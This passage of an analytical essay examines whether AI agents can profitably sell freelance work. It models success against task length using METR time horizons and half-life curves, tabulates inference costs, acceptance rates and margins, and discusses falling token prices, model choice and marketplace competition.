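Ord fitted this curve to data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' success rates with the time people needed for the same tasks. METR defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is the half-life in Ord's model.

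Experiments that change only the length of a task give similar results. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) collected 10,664 runs, and a curve like Ord's fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some critical length and then dropped. How steeply success declined depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model.

### The "Agent Economics" estimate

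Stakenborg's forum estimate, mentioned earlier for its eight-hour task, adds prices to the half-life model. It assumes that each step costs $0.22, that an hour of human work takes 80 steps, and that the agent has a five-hour half-life. It adds up to 35% to the cost of long jobs to account for the growing record. It prices human work at $150 an hour and review of the agent's work at 15% of that rate, for at most four hours.

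| Job length | Chance of success | Expected attempts | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87.1% | 1.1 | $43 | $150 |
| 4 hours | 57.4% | 1.7 | $195 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 33.0% | 3.0 | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 10.9% | 9.2 | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 |
| 80 hours | 0.002% | 65,536 | $124 million | $12,000 |

In these figures, an agent costs half as much as a person for an eight-hour job, and the two costs are equal at about 13 or 14 hours. Stakenborg, however, describes agents as roughly cost-competitive at eight hours. A second table in the same post lists the agent's cost for an eight-hour job as 1.5 times the human cost when a step costs $0.25. That can't be right, because the formula gives about 0.55 times.

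The 80-hour figure follows from the formula, since 80 hours is 16 half-lives and 2^16 is 65,536. But it depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and Ord no longer defends that shape. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the success rate falls more slowly on long tasks. The curve becomes 0.5^((t/h)^k), with k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the 80-hour job needs about 39 attempts and costs about $74,000, which is far below $124 million but still six times what a person would cost.

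The slower decline could mean that agents make fewer mistakes as they get further into a long task, but a mix of easy and hard long tasks would also make the average fall more slowly than a half-life curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a time-horizon curve can't distinguish these two explanations. In repeated runs of the same tasks, Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older data, the runs suggested that the rate rises, under assumptions that the data can't verify. If the mix of tasks explains the slower decline, a seller gains most from long jobs by recognising the easy ones.

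### The same estimate at freelance rates

A freelancer who charges the Remote Labor Index's average of $22 an hour keeps $19.80 after a 10% platform fee. Stakenborg's agent costs $17.60 in inference to attempt an hour's worth of work, so even if it never failed, the margin would be only $2.20 an hour.

With a five-hour half-life, failed attempts use up that $2.20 on any job longer than about 51 minutes. A job of around 25 minutes is the most profitable and leaves 48 cents before the seller pays for review. Review would cost $3.30 an hour even if the reviewer earned only the freelance rate, so no job length is profitable after that cost.

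A longer half-life barely changes this result. If it were 40 hours, the most profitable job would leave less than $4, which wouldn't cover even a $5 cost of winning the contract. Stakenborg calls the half-life "the whole game", which is reasonable when the work sells for $150 an hour and an attempt costs an eighth of that, but at freelance prices the agent first needs a lower cost per step.

An agent can get a lower cost per step, because $0.22 is high for late 2026. The 200-step job priced earlier costs $16.86 on Fable 5.2, or about 8.4 cents a step. At 80 steps per hour of human work, that is $6.74 an hour.

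### Longer time horizons

Agents' time horizons have also grown. The best model in METR's 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available in November 2026. Benjamin Todd of the organisation 80,000 Hours extrapolated that estimate from another measure of capability.

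The table below shows the net margin per accepted job, recalculated with these longer horizons. It uses a rate of $22 an hour, a 10% fee, $6.74 of inference per hour of work, $5 to win each contract, and $10 of revisions and review per accepted job. It assumes the cost per step stays the same on long jobs, which would require the scaffold to keep the record short.

| Job length | 5-hour half-life | 16-hour half-life | 40-hour half-life |
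|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $14 | $31 | $35 |
| 8 hours | −$30 | $65 | $81 |
| 16 hours | −$731 | $81 | $158 |
| 24 hours | −$4,183 | −$7 | $212 |
| 40 hours | −$69,557 | −$772 | $232 |
| 80 hours | −$35.7 million | −$15,851 | −$604 |

In each column, the margin peaks when the job is slightly shorter than the half-life. With a 16-hour half-life, the most profitable job takes a person 13 or 14 hours and leaves about $85. Hamilton's curve reduces the losses on longer jobs without moving the peak much. With k at 0.6, the 24-hour job makes $61 instead of losing $7, and the 40-hour job loses $131 instead of $772.

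A seller could try to avoid these losses by splitting a long job into pieces and checking each one before starting the next. Splitting without checks saves nothing, because every piece still has to be right. With a five-hour half-life, inference for a 24-hour job costs about $4,500 per success in one piece, but only $214 in twelve two-hour pieces if a free and accurate check follows each one. For software, tests can come close to such checks. A 3D model or a video would have to be checked by a person or by the unreliable automated judges described earlier.

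Kwa and colleagues caution that they measured METR's horizons on tasks that software can score automatically, with lax limits on resources and no other agents to deal with. They found that the horizon for 80% success is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Agents also struggled in "messier" environments, where they get no clear feedback or have to look for information themselves, and freelance jobs often involve both.

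In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

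The human times on which the horizons are based are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could then be 7 hours or 37, which is almost the whole range of the table.

For short jobs, length may hardly matter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that METR's tasks get little harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. This is of little use to a seller, because a 30-minute job pays $11 at the average rate, which is less than the fee plus $10 of revisions.

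### Success on real research tasks

Results from inside AI companies suggest that success rates start lower but fall more slowly as tasks get longer. In October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If 46% is the rate at three hours, the half-life model predicts only 21% at six hours.

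Agents were less reliable on short tasks than METR's horizons suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's data give lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

With the costs in the table above and OpenAI's success rates, a three-hour freelance job would lose about $5 and a six-hour one about $21. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

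### Ord's hourly costs

The calculations so far assume that an agent's inference cost per hour of human work is the same for jobs of every length. In December 2025 Ord checked this assumption using a METR chart that shows how several models' time horizons grew with spending on computation. Ord divided the cost of a task at a model's 50% horizon by the task's length in human hours.

Each model was cheapest per hour at a particular task length. At their cheapest lengths, Grok 4 cost about $0.40 an hour and OpenAI's o3 about $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour.

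At a 50% success rate, the fee for each accepted job has to cover two attempts on average, so at the average freelance rate an attempt can cost at most $9.90 per hour of work. GPT-5 already exceeded that limit on 45-minute tasks. These prices are from 2025, but the pattern suggests that sellers should take jobs much shorter than the longest an agent can manage.

Readers of the forum where Ord posted the analysis questioned whether it measured agents or METR's set-up. One argued that long tasks look expensive because the scaffold keeps resending a growing record, and that a commercial team would reuse existing code and give routine parts to a cheaper model. Another thought a different benchmark's leaderboard showed roughly the opposite trend. Ord replied that the data, only part of what METR has, could raise the question but not really answer it. Ord also suggested, in a reply to Stakenborg,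 that if success falls more slowly than the half-life model predicts, the main obstacle on long jobs may be the cost of human checking.

Employers with expensive staff can afford much higher costs. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computation a day in October 2026, while an eight-hour day of freelance work at the average rate brings in $176.

### Why longer freelance projects aren't harder

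On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long the professional had taken and found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. The half-life model fits this result poorly. If Fable 5 passed 16% of projects at the median length of 11.5 hours, it should have passed about 40% of projects half as long and 2.5% of those twice as long. A gentle decline could go undetected in a benchmark of 240 projects, but probably not one that steep.

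Both findings can be true because jobs take people longer for different reasons in the two kinds of work. In a software task, extra hours usually mean more steps that depend on earlier ones, so an agent has more chances to make a mistake that causes the whole task to fail. In freelance work, many of the hours go into manual labour that a computer can do quickly. The Center's examples include digital art, which can take a person hours and a model minutes. When an agent fails because it can't do a kind of work at all, such as transcribing music, the length of the job makes little difference.

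The mix of projects could also hide an effect of length. For example, longer animation projects might be harder than shorter ones, but the overall rate could still be flat if agents do better in the categories with the longest projects. The Center did not break down the results by both category and length. It also says the pattern may change as models improve. Once agents can do most kinds of work, a larger share of their failures will come from accumulated mistakes, and length could start to matter.

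If success doesn't depend on length, longer jobs leave a larger margin. If Fable 5.2 kept its 41% acceptance rate at every length, with the costs used in the half-life table, it would lose $8 on a four-hour job, because the price is too low to cover bids and revisions. It would make $5 on an eight-hour job, $116 on a 40-hour job and $254 on an 80-hour job. If an attempt cost $50 regardless of length, because the agent does in minutes what takes a person days, it would make about $1,440 on the 80-hour job.

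These profits require an acceptance rate that is high and doesn't fall as jobs get longer. At Fable 5's rate of 15.8%, inference at $6.74 per hour of work comes to about $43 per accepted hour, more than twice what the worker keeps, so longer jobs would increase the loss. The Center's test of length also predates Fable 5.2, whose 99 accepted projects may be distributed differently across job lengths.

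An agent also needs a larger reserve for long jobs. At $6.74 an hour, one attempt at an 80-hour job costs about $540. An agent with a 41% acceptance rate has a 12% chance of four rejections in a row, which would cost it almost $2,200 including bids.

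## How do cheaper tokens and more reliable agents change the margin?

On the $200 job in the worked example, a tenfold cut in inference cost turns a loss of $174 per accepted job into a profit of about $108. Raising the acceptance rate from 16% to 80% instead gives a profit of about $101. Both together give about $158, and further progress on either could not raise it above $165. Agents have become far more reliable in the past year, and inference has become cheaper for sellers who switch models. But estimates of how fast inference is getting cheaper range from 40% a year to 900-fold a year.

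### What a dollar or a percentage point is worth

In the formula M = (1 − f)P − R − (C + w)/p, the inference cost of an attempt (C) and the acceptance rate (p) appear only in the last term. Cutting C by $1 raises M by 1/p dollars, and raising p by one percentage point raises M by about (C + w)/(100p²) dollars.

The table below uses the worked example's costs: $50 of inference per attempt and $5 to win each contract.

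| Acceptance rate | Gain in M from $1 off each attempt | Gain in M per extra percentage point of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | $6.25 | $21.48 |
| 41% (Fable 5.2) | $2.42 | $3.23 |
| 80% | $1.25 | $0.86 |

At a 16% acceptance rate, the fee for one accepted job has to cover 6.25 attempts, so cutting a dollar from the cost of each attempt saves $6.25. At 80%, the fee has to cover only 1.25 attempts, so the same cut saves $1.25. Price cuts therefore help unreliable agents most, and so does extra reliability, because these agents have more failed attempts to eliminate. Each percentage point of reliability adds slightly less than the one before, so going from 16% to 17% adds $20.22 per accepted job, rather than the $21.48 implied by the rate of gain at exactly 16%.

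These gains are per accepted job, and an unreliable agent has few accepted jobs. Over 100 jobs taken, cutting the cost of each attempt by $1 saves any agent $100. Raising the acceptance rate by one percentage point adds one payment, worth $170 after the fee and revisions, whether the agent starts at 16% or 80%. A reliable agent therefore earns more by improving, even though its margin per accepted job barely changes.

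### The worked example with cheaper tokens and better work

In every row of the next table, the contract price stays at $200, the platform fee at 10%, revisions and review at $10 per accepted job, and the cost of winning a contract at $5.

| Scenario | What it assumes | M | Result over 100 jobs taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 per attempt, 16% accepted | −$173.75 | −$2,780 |
| Cheaper tokens | $5 per attempt, with work no better or worse than before | $107.50 | $1,720 |
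| More reliable agent | $50 per attempt, 80% accepted | $101.25 | $8,100 |
| Both | $5 per attempt, 80% accepted | $157.50 | $12,600 |
| Ceiling | Free inference, every job accepted | $165.00 | $16,500 |

Either change alone gives a similar margin because both cut the cost per accepted job by similar factors. A fivefold rise in p divides the whole cost by five, from $343.75 to $68.75, because the agent needs fewer contracts and fewer attempts for each accepted job. A tenfold cut in C doesn't reduce the bidding cost, so the cost of taking a job falls from $55 to $10, a factor of 5.5. But the more reliable agent makes almost five times as much money in total, because 80 clients pay it instead of 16.

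The ceiling is (1 − f)P − R − w, because even an agent that computes for free and never fails has to pay the platform, make the changes the client asks for and win one contract for each job. Better agents may need fewer revisions and less checking, but even if R fell to zero, the ceiling would rise only to $175.

Cheaper tokens can't make up for expensive bids when most of an agent's work is rejected. Winning a contract is roughly estimated to cost $45 for an Upwork account without invitations. At that cost, an agent with a 16% acceptance rate loses $111 per accepted job even if inference is free. With an 80% acceptance rate, it makes $51 per accepted job even if inference costs $50 per attempt.

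### How fast inference is getting cheaper

Agents have clearly become more reliable on the Remote Labor Index, where the top score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. The fall in inference cost is harder to quantify because researchers measure different things.

Epoch AI tracked how quickly the price per token fell for models matching a given score on one of six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the prices of reaching other milestones fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

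The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. The Brooks Review's *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026), a blog analysis of data from the testing company Artificial Analysis, estimates the cost of models' output per task. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, costs half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol but writes almost twice as many tokens, so its output costs 72 cents per task, compared with 78 cents for GPT-5.6 Sol.

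Costs can also fall while token prices rise. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that both solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The April 2025 model used 43 million tokens, and the December model used about five million. The December model's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell threefold.

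Two groups have therefore measured the cost of reaching a given score, which depends on both prices and token counts. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and puts the fall in this cost at 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, an OpenAI model from January 2025 scored 75% on graduate-level science questions at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

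*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Those rates are for models that offered the best score for their price. The fall is almost half as fast when all models are included. The paper has only 21 data points for software engineering, the benchmark closest to freelance work.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall. Zhu used 21,024 list prices to estimate how the price per token changed across all models on sale, after adjusting for their capability. The adjusted price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%, but it did not fall in the last seven months of that period.

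However, Gundlach and colleagues also report that the cost of running the best models of the day on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grew larger and reasoned for longer.

The table applies each rate for one year to the worked example's $50 attempt. The acceptance rate stays at 16% except in the last row, where a better model would also get more work accepted.

| Source | What it measures | Change in a year | C after a year | M after a year |
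|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a given score | 9 to 900 times cheaper | $5.56 to $0.06 | $104 to $138 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cost of reaching a given score | 13 times cheaper | $3.85 | $115 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a given score | 5 to 10 times cheaper | $10 to $5 | $76 to $108 |
| Zhu | Price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7 times cheaper | $30 | −$49 |
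| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the best models | 3 to 18 times more expensive | $150 to $900 | A loss unless p is above 91% |

The tenfold cut in the scenario table would take about 11 months at Roodman and Bye's rate and four and a half years at Zhu's.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the gap comes from which models the researchers count. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's estimate reflects all models on sale, including ones that few careful buyers would choose. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even when Zhu looked only at the cheapest model above a capability threshold, its price fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold.

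Token counts probably explain some of the rest. The Epoch study searches across models and reasoning settings, so it includes savings that a price per token leaves out, such as the one on FrontierMath, where a newer model needed far fewer tokens.

The cost of a capability also falls more slowly as it ages. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on graduate-level science questions, where the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

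Falling costs could help sellers who use the newest model. In the worked example, a seller using Fable 5.2 makes a profit of $36.67 per accepted job. If the cost of matching that model's acceptance rate fell 66% in a quarter, from $50 to $17 per attempt, the profit would rise to about $117.

Benchmark scores may exaggerate the fall in price. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning, a process called distillation. Epoch AI warns in its essay on inference costs that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Zhu found signs that test questions had leaked into training data for six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale. Leaving them out slowed the estimated fall in price from 40% to 29% a year, and the data could no longer rule out a rise.

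### Which measure enters C

C is what the seller pays for one attempt with their chosen model and settings. The closest published measure is the cost of reaching a fixed score, because holding the score fixed is like holding p fixed. It shows how C changes when a seller switches to a cheaper model that is just as good. The price per token is only one part of C, and the cost of running the best models applies to a seller who always upgrades.

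But the Epoch study's benchmarks are exam questions and games, not freelance jobs. A cheap model that matches an expensive one on chemistry questions may still make worse logos, in which case p falls along with C. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the cost of finished work, including retries, checks and human approval, would fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. This fits the formula, because cheaper tokens don't reduce the platform fee, the cost of bids or the reviewer's pay.

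Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task directly, by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. Zhu reported a result in the first version of the paper but withdrew it in November 2026. Three ways of calculating the trend give annual changes ranging from a 38% fall to a 120% rise, and none rules out zero change. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in summer 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months.

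Price indices also tend to ignore caching, which matters a great deal for agents. Zhu's prices combine three parts input with one part output and leave out the discount for cached text. In the coding runs behind *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, about 90% of the tokens were cached input and fewer than 4% were output, yet output made up over half the bill. At Kimi K3's prices, tokens in those runs cost an average of about $1 per million, compared with $6 per million for the three-to-one mix.

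An index that leaves out cached prices can also understate the price cuts that help agents most. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, an index based on a three-to-one mix would have fallen by only 20%, but the cost of the 200-step job fell by more than half.

A seller who stays with one model may not benefit much from these trends. Zhu found that the list prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Almost all of the improvement came in months when new models were released at prices close to those of weaker ones. C therefore tends to fall when the seller switches models, and after each switch the seller has to test the new model's acceptance rate.

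Token prices may not keep falling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in AI chips' capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, while Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) puts growth in token use at more than 25-fold. If demand keeps outgrowing capacity, providers will have less reason to cut prices. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may have subsidized part of the past fall in prices.

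### Do better agents have to cost more?

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of model and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but show almost no trend for flagship models.

An upgrade can raise C even when some prices fall. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic cut the price of writing to the cache by 75% for Fable 5.1, yet the model cost $3.69 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, 18% more than Fable 5's $3.14, because its reasoning and answers cost more. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.1 passed 13% more projects than Fable 5. If the cost of attempting a freelance job also rose by 18%, inference per accepted job would have cost about 4% more.

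Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers evidence that progress doesn't depend on higher spending. It measured the length of tasks that models could complete for no more than a set fraction of what a person would cost, and found that this length grew about as fast as it did without the limit. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the progress on graduate-level science questions was associated with higher spending, but much less of the progress in mathematics and software engineering was.

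A limit set as a share of human pay is looser when it is based on a higher wage. A quarter of a $120-an-hour engineer's pay is $30 an hour, which is more than the average freelance rate, so that limit would be too loose for a freelance seller.

### The newest model or a cheaper one?

A better model that costs more per attempt is worth using when the extra accepted work brings in more than the extra inference costs:

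[(1 − f)P − R] × increase in p > increase in C

The cost of winning a contract drops out because the agent pays it with either model.

In the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 tests, Fable 5's project pass rate was 7.5 percentage points higher than that of the cheaper Opus 4.8. On a $200 job, that difference is worth $170 × 0.075, or $12.75 per attempt.

If both models spent their full caps, $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other model, Fable 5 would cost $100 more per attempt and would be the better choice only on jobs that pay more than about $1,500. The table instead shows the case where each model spends a tenth of its cap, which is close to Fable 5's average on Agents' Last Exam. The difference would then be $10, and Fable 5 would be worth using.

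| $200 job, $5 to win each contract | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference per attempt | $5 | $15 |
| Net margin per accepted job (M) | $50.00 | $43.68 |
| Accepted jobs out of 100 | 8.3 | 15.8 |
| Profit over 100 jobs taken | $417 | $692 |
| Profit per dollar spent on inference and bids | $0.42 | $0.35 |

Opus 4.8 has the higher margin per accepted job, but Fable 5 makes more money from the same 100 contracts. A seller who can win only a limited number of contracts would do better with Fable 5. A seller with plenty of offers and little cash would do better with Opus 4.8, at least until bad reviews hurt its business, since it would disappoint 92 clients out of 100.

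The job's price also matters. On a $100 job, Fable 5's higher acceptance rate is worth only $6 per attempt, so Opus 4.8 is the better choice. On a job at the benchmark's mean price of about $632, it is worth $42.

The gap between models can also be much larger. Fable 5.2's pass rate on the projects was 20 percentage points higher than Opus 5.5's, so on a $200 job a seller could pay up to $34 more per attempt to use Fable.

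A large price cut can outweigh a considerable loss of quality. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), a guide for startup founders, lists OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. At Astra's 20.8% acceptance rate, the agent in the worked example loses $94 per accepted job when each attempt costs $50, but would make $98 if each attempt cost $10. At $10 per attempt, it would still break even if clients accepted only 8.8% of its work.

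General test scores are a poor way to find such bargains. Tom's Hardware claims that mid-range models offer 90% of the capability of flagship models at a sixth of the cost, but a model that scores 90% as high on a test may not get 90% as many jobs accepted. GPT-5.5, for example, slightly outscored Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam at a much lower cost, but successfully completed far fewer freelance projects.

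A seller can also try a cheap model first and pay for an expensive one only if the first draft fails. This saves money when the cheap model's cost is less than its success rate multiplied by the expensive model's cost. The 200-step job costs 51 cents on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $16.86 on Fable 5.2, so DeepSeek's model would have to succeed on just over 3% of jobs. Opus 4.8 at $5 would not be worth trying before Fable 5 at $15, because it would have to succeed on a third of jobs. As with retries, the saving depends on the agent recognising a good draft. If the agent wrongly approves the cheap model's failures, the seller loses jobs that the expensive model could have done.

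## Will freelance prices stay high enough to leave a margin?

Prices probably won't stay high enough to leave a margin on small jobs that clients can easily hand to an agent themselves. Clients and rival sellers can buy the same cheap, reliable models that raise a freelance agent's margin, so competition should push prices down towards the cost of doing the work. If the price in the worked example fell from $200 to $100, an agent with Fable 5.2's acceptance rate would go from a profit of about $37 per accepted job to a loss of about $53. So far, the evidence that clients are buying fewer small jobs is stronger than the evidence that they are paying less for the same job.

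### The worked example at half the price

Cutting the price by $100 lowers M by $90 in every case, because the platform would have kept the other $10. The table leaves all other costs unchanged. Its last column gives the price at which the agent breaks even:

break-even price = [R + (C + w)/p] / (1 − f)

| Scenario | M at $200 | M at $100 | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: $50 per attempt, 16% accepted | −$173.75 | −$263.75 | $393 |
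| Fable 5.2's acceptance rate: $50 per attempt, 41% accepted | $36.67 | −$53.33 | $159 |
| Cheaper tokens: $5 per attempt, 16% accepted | $107.50 | $17.50 | $81 |
| More reliable agent: $50 per attempt, 80% accepted | $101.25 | $11.25 | $88 |
| Both: $5 per attempt, 80% accepted | $157.50 | $67.50 | $25 |

If many sellers ran agents like the one in the last row, they could profitably undercut each other until the price fell to about $25. A person who charges $22 an hour would have to finish the job in 68 minutes to match that price.

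Falling inference costs would help, but perhaps not fast enough. If prices halved, the agent with Fable 5.2's acceptance rate would keep its $37 profit only if its cost per attempt fell from $50 to about $13. That would take about six months at the 13-fold annual fall that Roodman and Bye report, and more than two and a half years at Zhu's 40% a year. Rivals' costs would fall too, so they could cut prices again.

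### Why clients might still pay more than cost

The simplest reason is that using an agent takes time. A client who runs the agent in the last row directly pays about $6 in inference per finished job, with no bids or worker's platform fee to cover. A seller with the same agent has to charge at least $25. Hiring the seller makes sense only if it saves the client at least $19 worth of trouble, or about 22 minutes for someone whose time is worth $50 an hour.

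If running the agent took two hours longer than briefing a freelancer and checking the result, the client could pay the seller up to $106 and be no worse off. If it took 15 minutes longer, the client would pay less than $19, which would not cover the seller's costs. Developers are trying to make agents easier to use, so this source of profit is likely to shrink.

Sellers may also be better than buyers at specifying the work. A shop owner who wants a logo may not know which file formats a printer needs, while an experienced seller would include them in the agent's instructions. Better instructions can raise the acceptance rate without a better model, but rivals can copy them or write similar ones.

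Reputation is harder to copy, because a new competitor can rent the same model in minutes but has no quick way to get an account with 200 good reviews. Clients also seem to trust a person who uses AI more than AI working alone. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* describes an internal survey in which 66% of clients expressed high trust in work from freelancers who use AI tools, against 26% for work delivered by AI alone. Upwork makes money from freelancers, so it has an interest in this result. If the gap is real, a firm with a human account manager could charge more than an agent that openly works by itself.

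Finally, many clients are slow to change how they get work done. This can keep prices up for a few years, but clients who learn to use an agent no longer need to pay the old price.

### Firms that moved spending from freelancers to AI

The most direct evidence on clients comes from Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for businesses. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracked thousands of firms' spending on seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and on two AI providers, OpenAI and Anthropic. All of the firms had bought freelance work in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Three years later, more than half spent nothing on the marketplaces.

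Stevens used difference-in-differences to estimate how much AI spending replaced a dollar of freelance spending. He grouped firms by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, then compared how spending changed in the firms that had relied on freelancers most and least. By the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share had fallen 15 percentage points more in the firms that had relied on them most, and the AI providers' share had risen 0.8 points more.

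Stevens estimates that the most exposed firms spent three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending, and that firms in the middle group spent 30 cents more. He thinks the true figure lies between the two. The lower estimate is imprecise. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents, and the 20- to 25-fold saving that Stevens reports implies four or five cents. Three cents would mean a 33-fold saving. The estimate for the middle group is statistically significant only in the last quarter.

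The most exposed firms were spending significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in early 2022, so their spending may have been falling before ChatGPT. Grouping firms by data from a single quarter could make this problem worse. A firm that happened to have a large freelance project in spring 2022 would be placed in the most exposed group, and its freelance spending would probably fall afterwards even without AI.

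Another limitation is that Stevens could see what firms paid AI providers but not what they paid the staff who set up and ran the AI. At three cents on the dollar, a client would replace a $200 job with $6 of AI spending. If an employee earning $50 an hour also spent an hour on it, the total cost would be $56. The data also leave out AI bought from Google and Microsoft, and they don't show which jobs the firms stopped buying or whether AI did them instead.

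At the lower estimate, the client's alternative to a $200 job would cost $6, and none of the agents in the earlier table could match that price. At the higher estimate of 30 cents on the dollar, it would cost $60. The cheapest and most reliable agent could charge that and keep $31.50 per accepted job, but the other four would lose money.

### The jobs that clients still post

Clients who try AI first take the easiest jobs off the market. Suppose a seller's agent could do 41% of jobs, as Fable 5.2 can in the Remote Labor Index, and clients had an agent that could do the same ones. If half of the clients with those jobs used their own agent instead of hiring, 79 of every 100 jobs would still reach the marketplace. The seller's agent could do 21 of those, so its acceptance rate would fall to 26%.

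On $200 jobs with attempts that cost $50, that change would turn the $37 profit into a loss of about $42, even at the same price. The profit would disappear once about a third of the clients with suitable jobs did the work themselves. Benchmarks can't measure this problem because they use a fixed set of projects.

Many people already seem to try AI first. PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,098 American consumers in early September. Among those who had needed digital or creative work, 57.5% had used AI to do it themselves and 19.1% had paid or hired someone. Some of the 57.5% would never have hired a freelancer, so the share of paid work lost to AI is probably smaller. Businesses may also behave differently from consumers.

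Some clients return to freelance marketplaces when AI's work isn't good enough. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, listings on Freelancer.com for correcting AI-generated work rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. One client offered an illustrator about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book and expected each to take 15 minutes. The illustrator, who charges $65 an hour, turned the job down. Another freelancer spent two or three hours on each card of a tarot deck in which AI had drawn people with extra fingers and two left feet.

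Jobs repairing a model's failed work are a poor fit for an agent. The model that failed may be much like the agent's own, and clients often expect the repair to be quick and cheap. A seller with a better model or better software might succeed where the client failed, but the benchmark's average acceptance rate would be too high an estimate for this kind of work.

### Competition between sellers

Clients on Upwork now appear to give more weight to price and less to workers' backgrounds. Siddiq and Zhang used 2.26 million contracts, from January 2021 to March 2026, to predict how many contracts each worker would win in a quarter. Their model used each worker's profile text, education and job history, past ratings, and posted hourly rate. They calculated how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction, and compared job categories more exposed to AI with those less exposed, before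 and after ChatGPT's release.

In the most exposed categories, the combined importance of workers' skills, credentials and reputation fell by about 7.8% relative to a category with no exposure, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. Both effects grew over time. Demand also shifted to cheaper workers, and workers with strong profiles lost some of their advantage. Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as labour becoming more like a commodity, with clients treating one worker's output as a substitute for another's.

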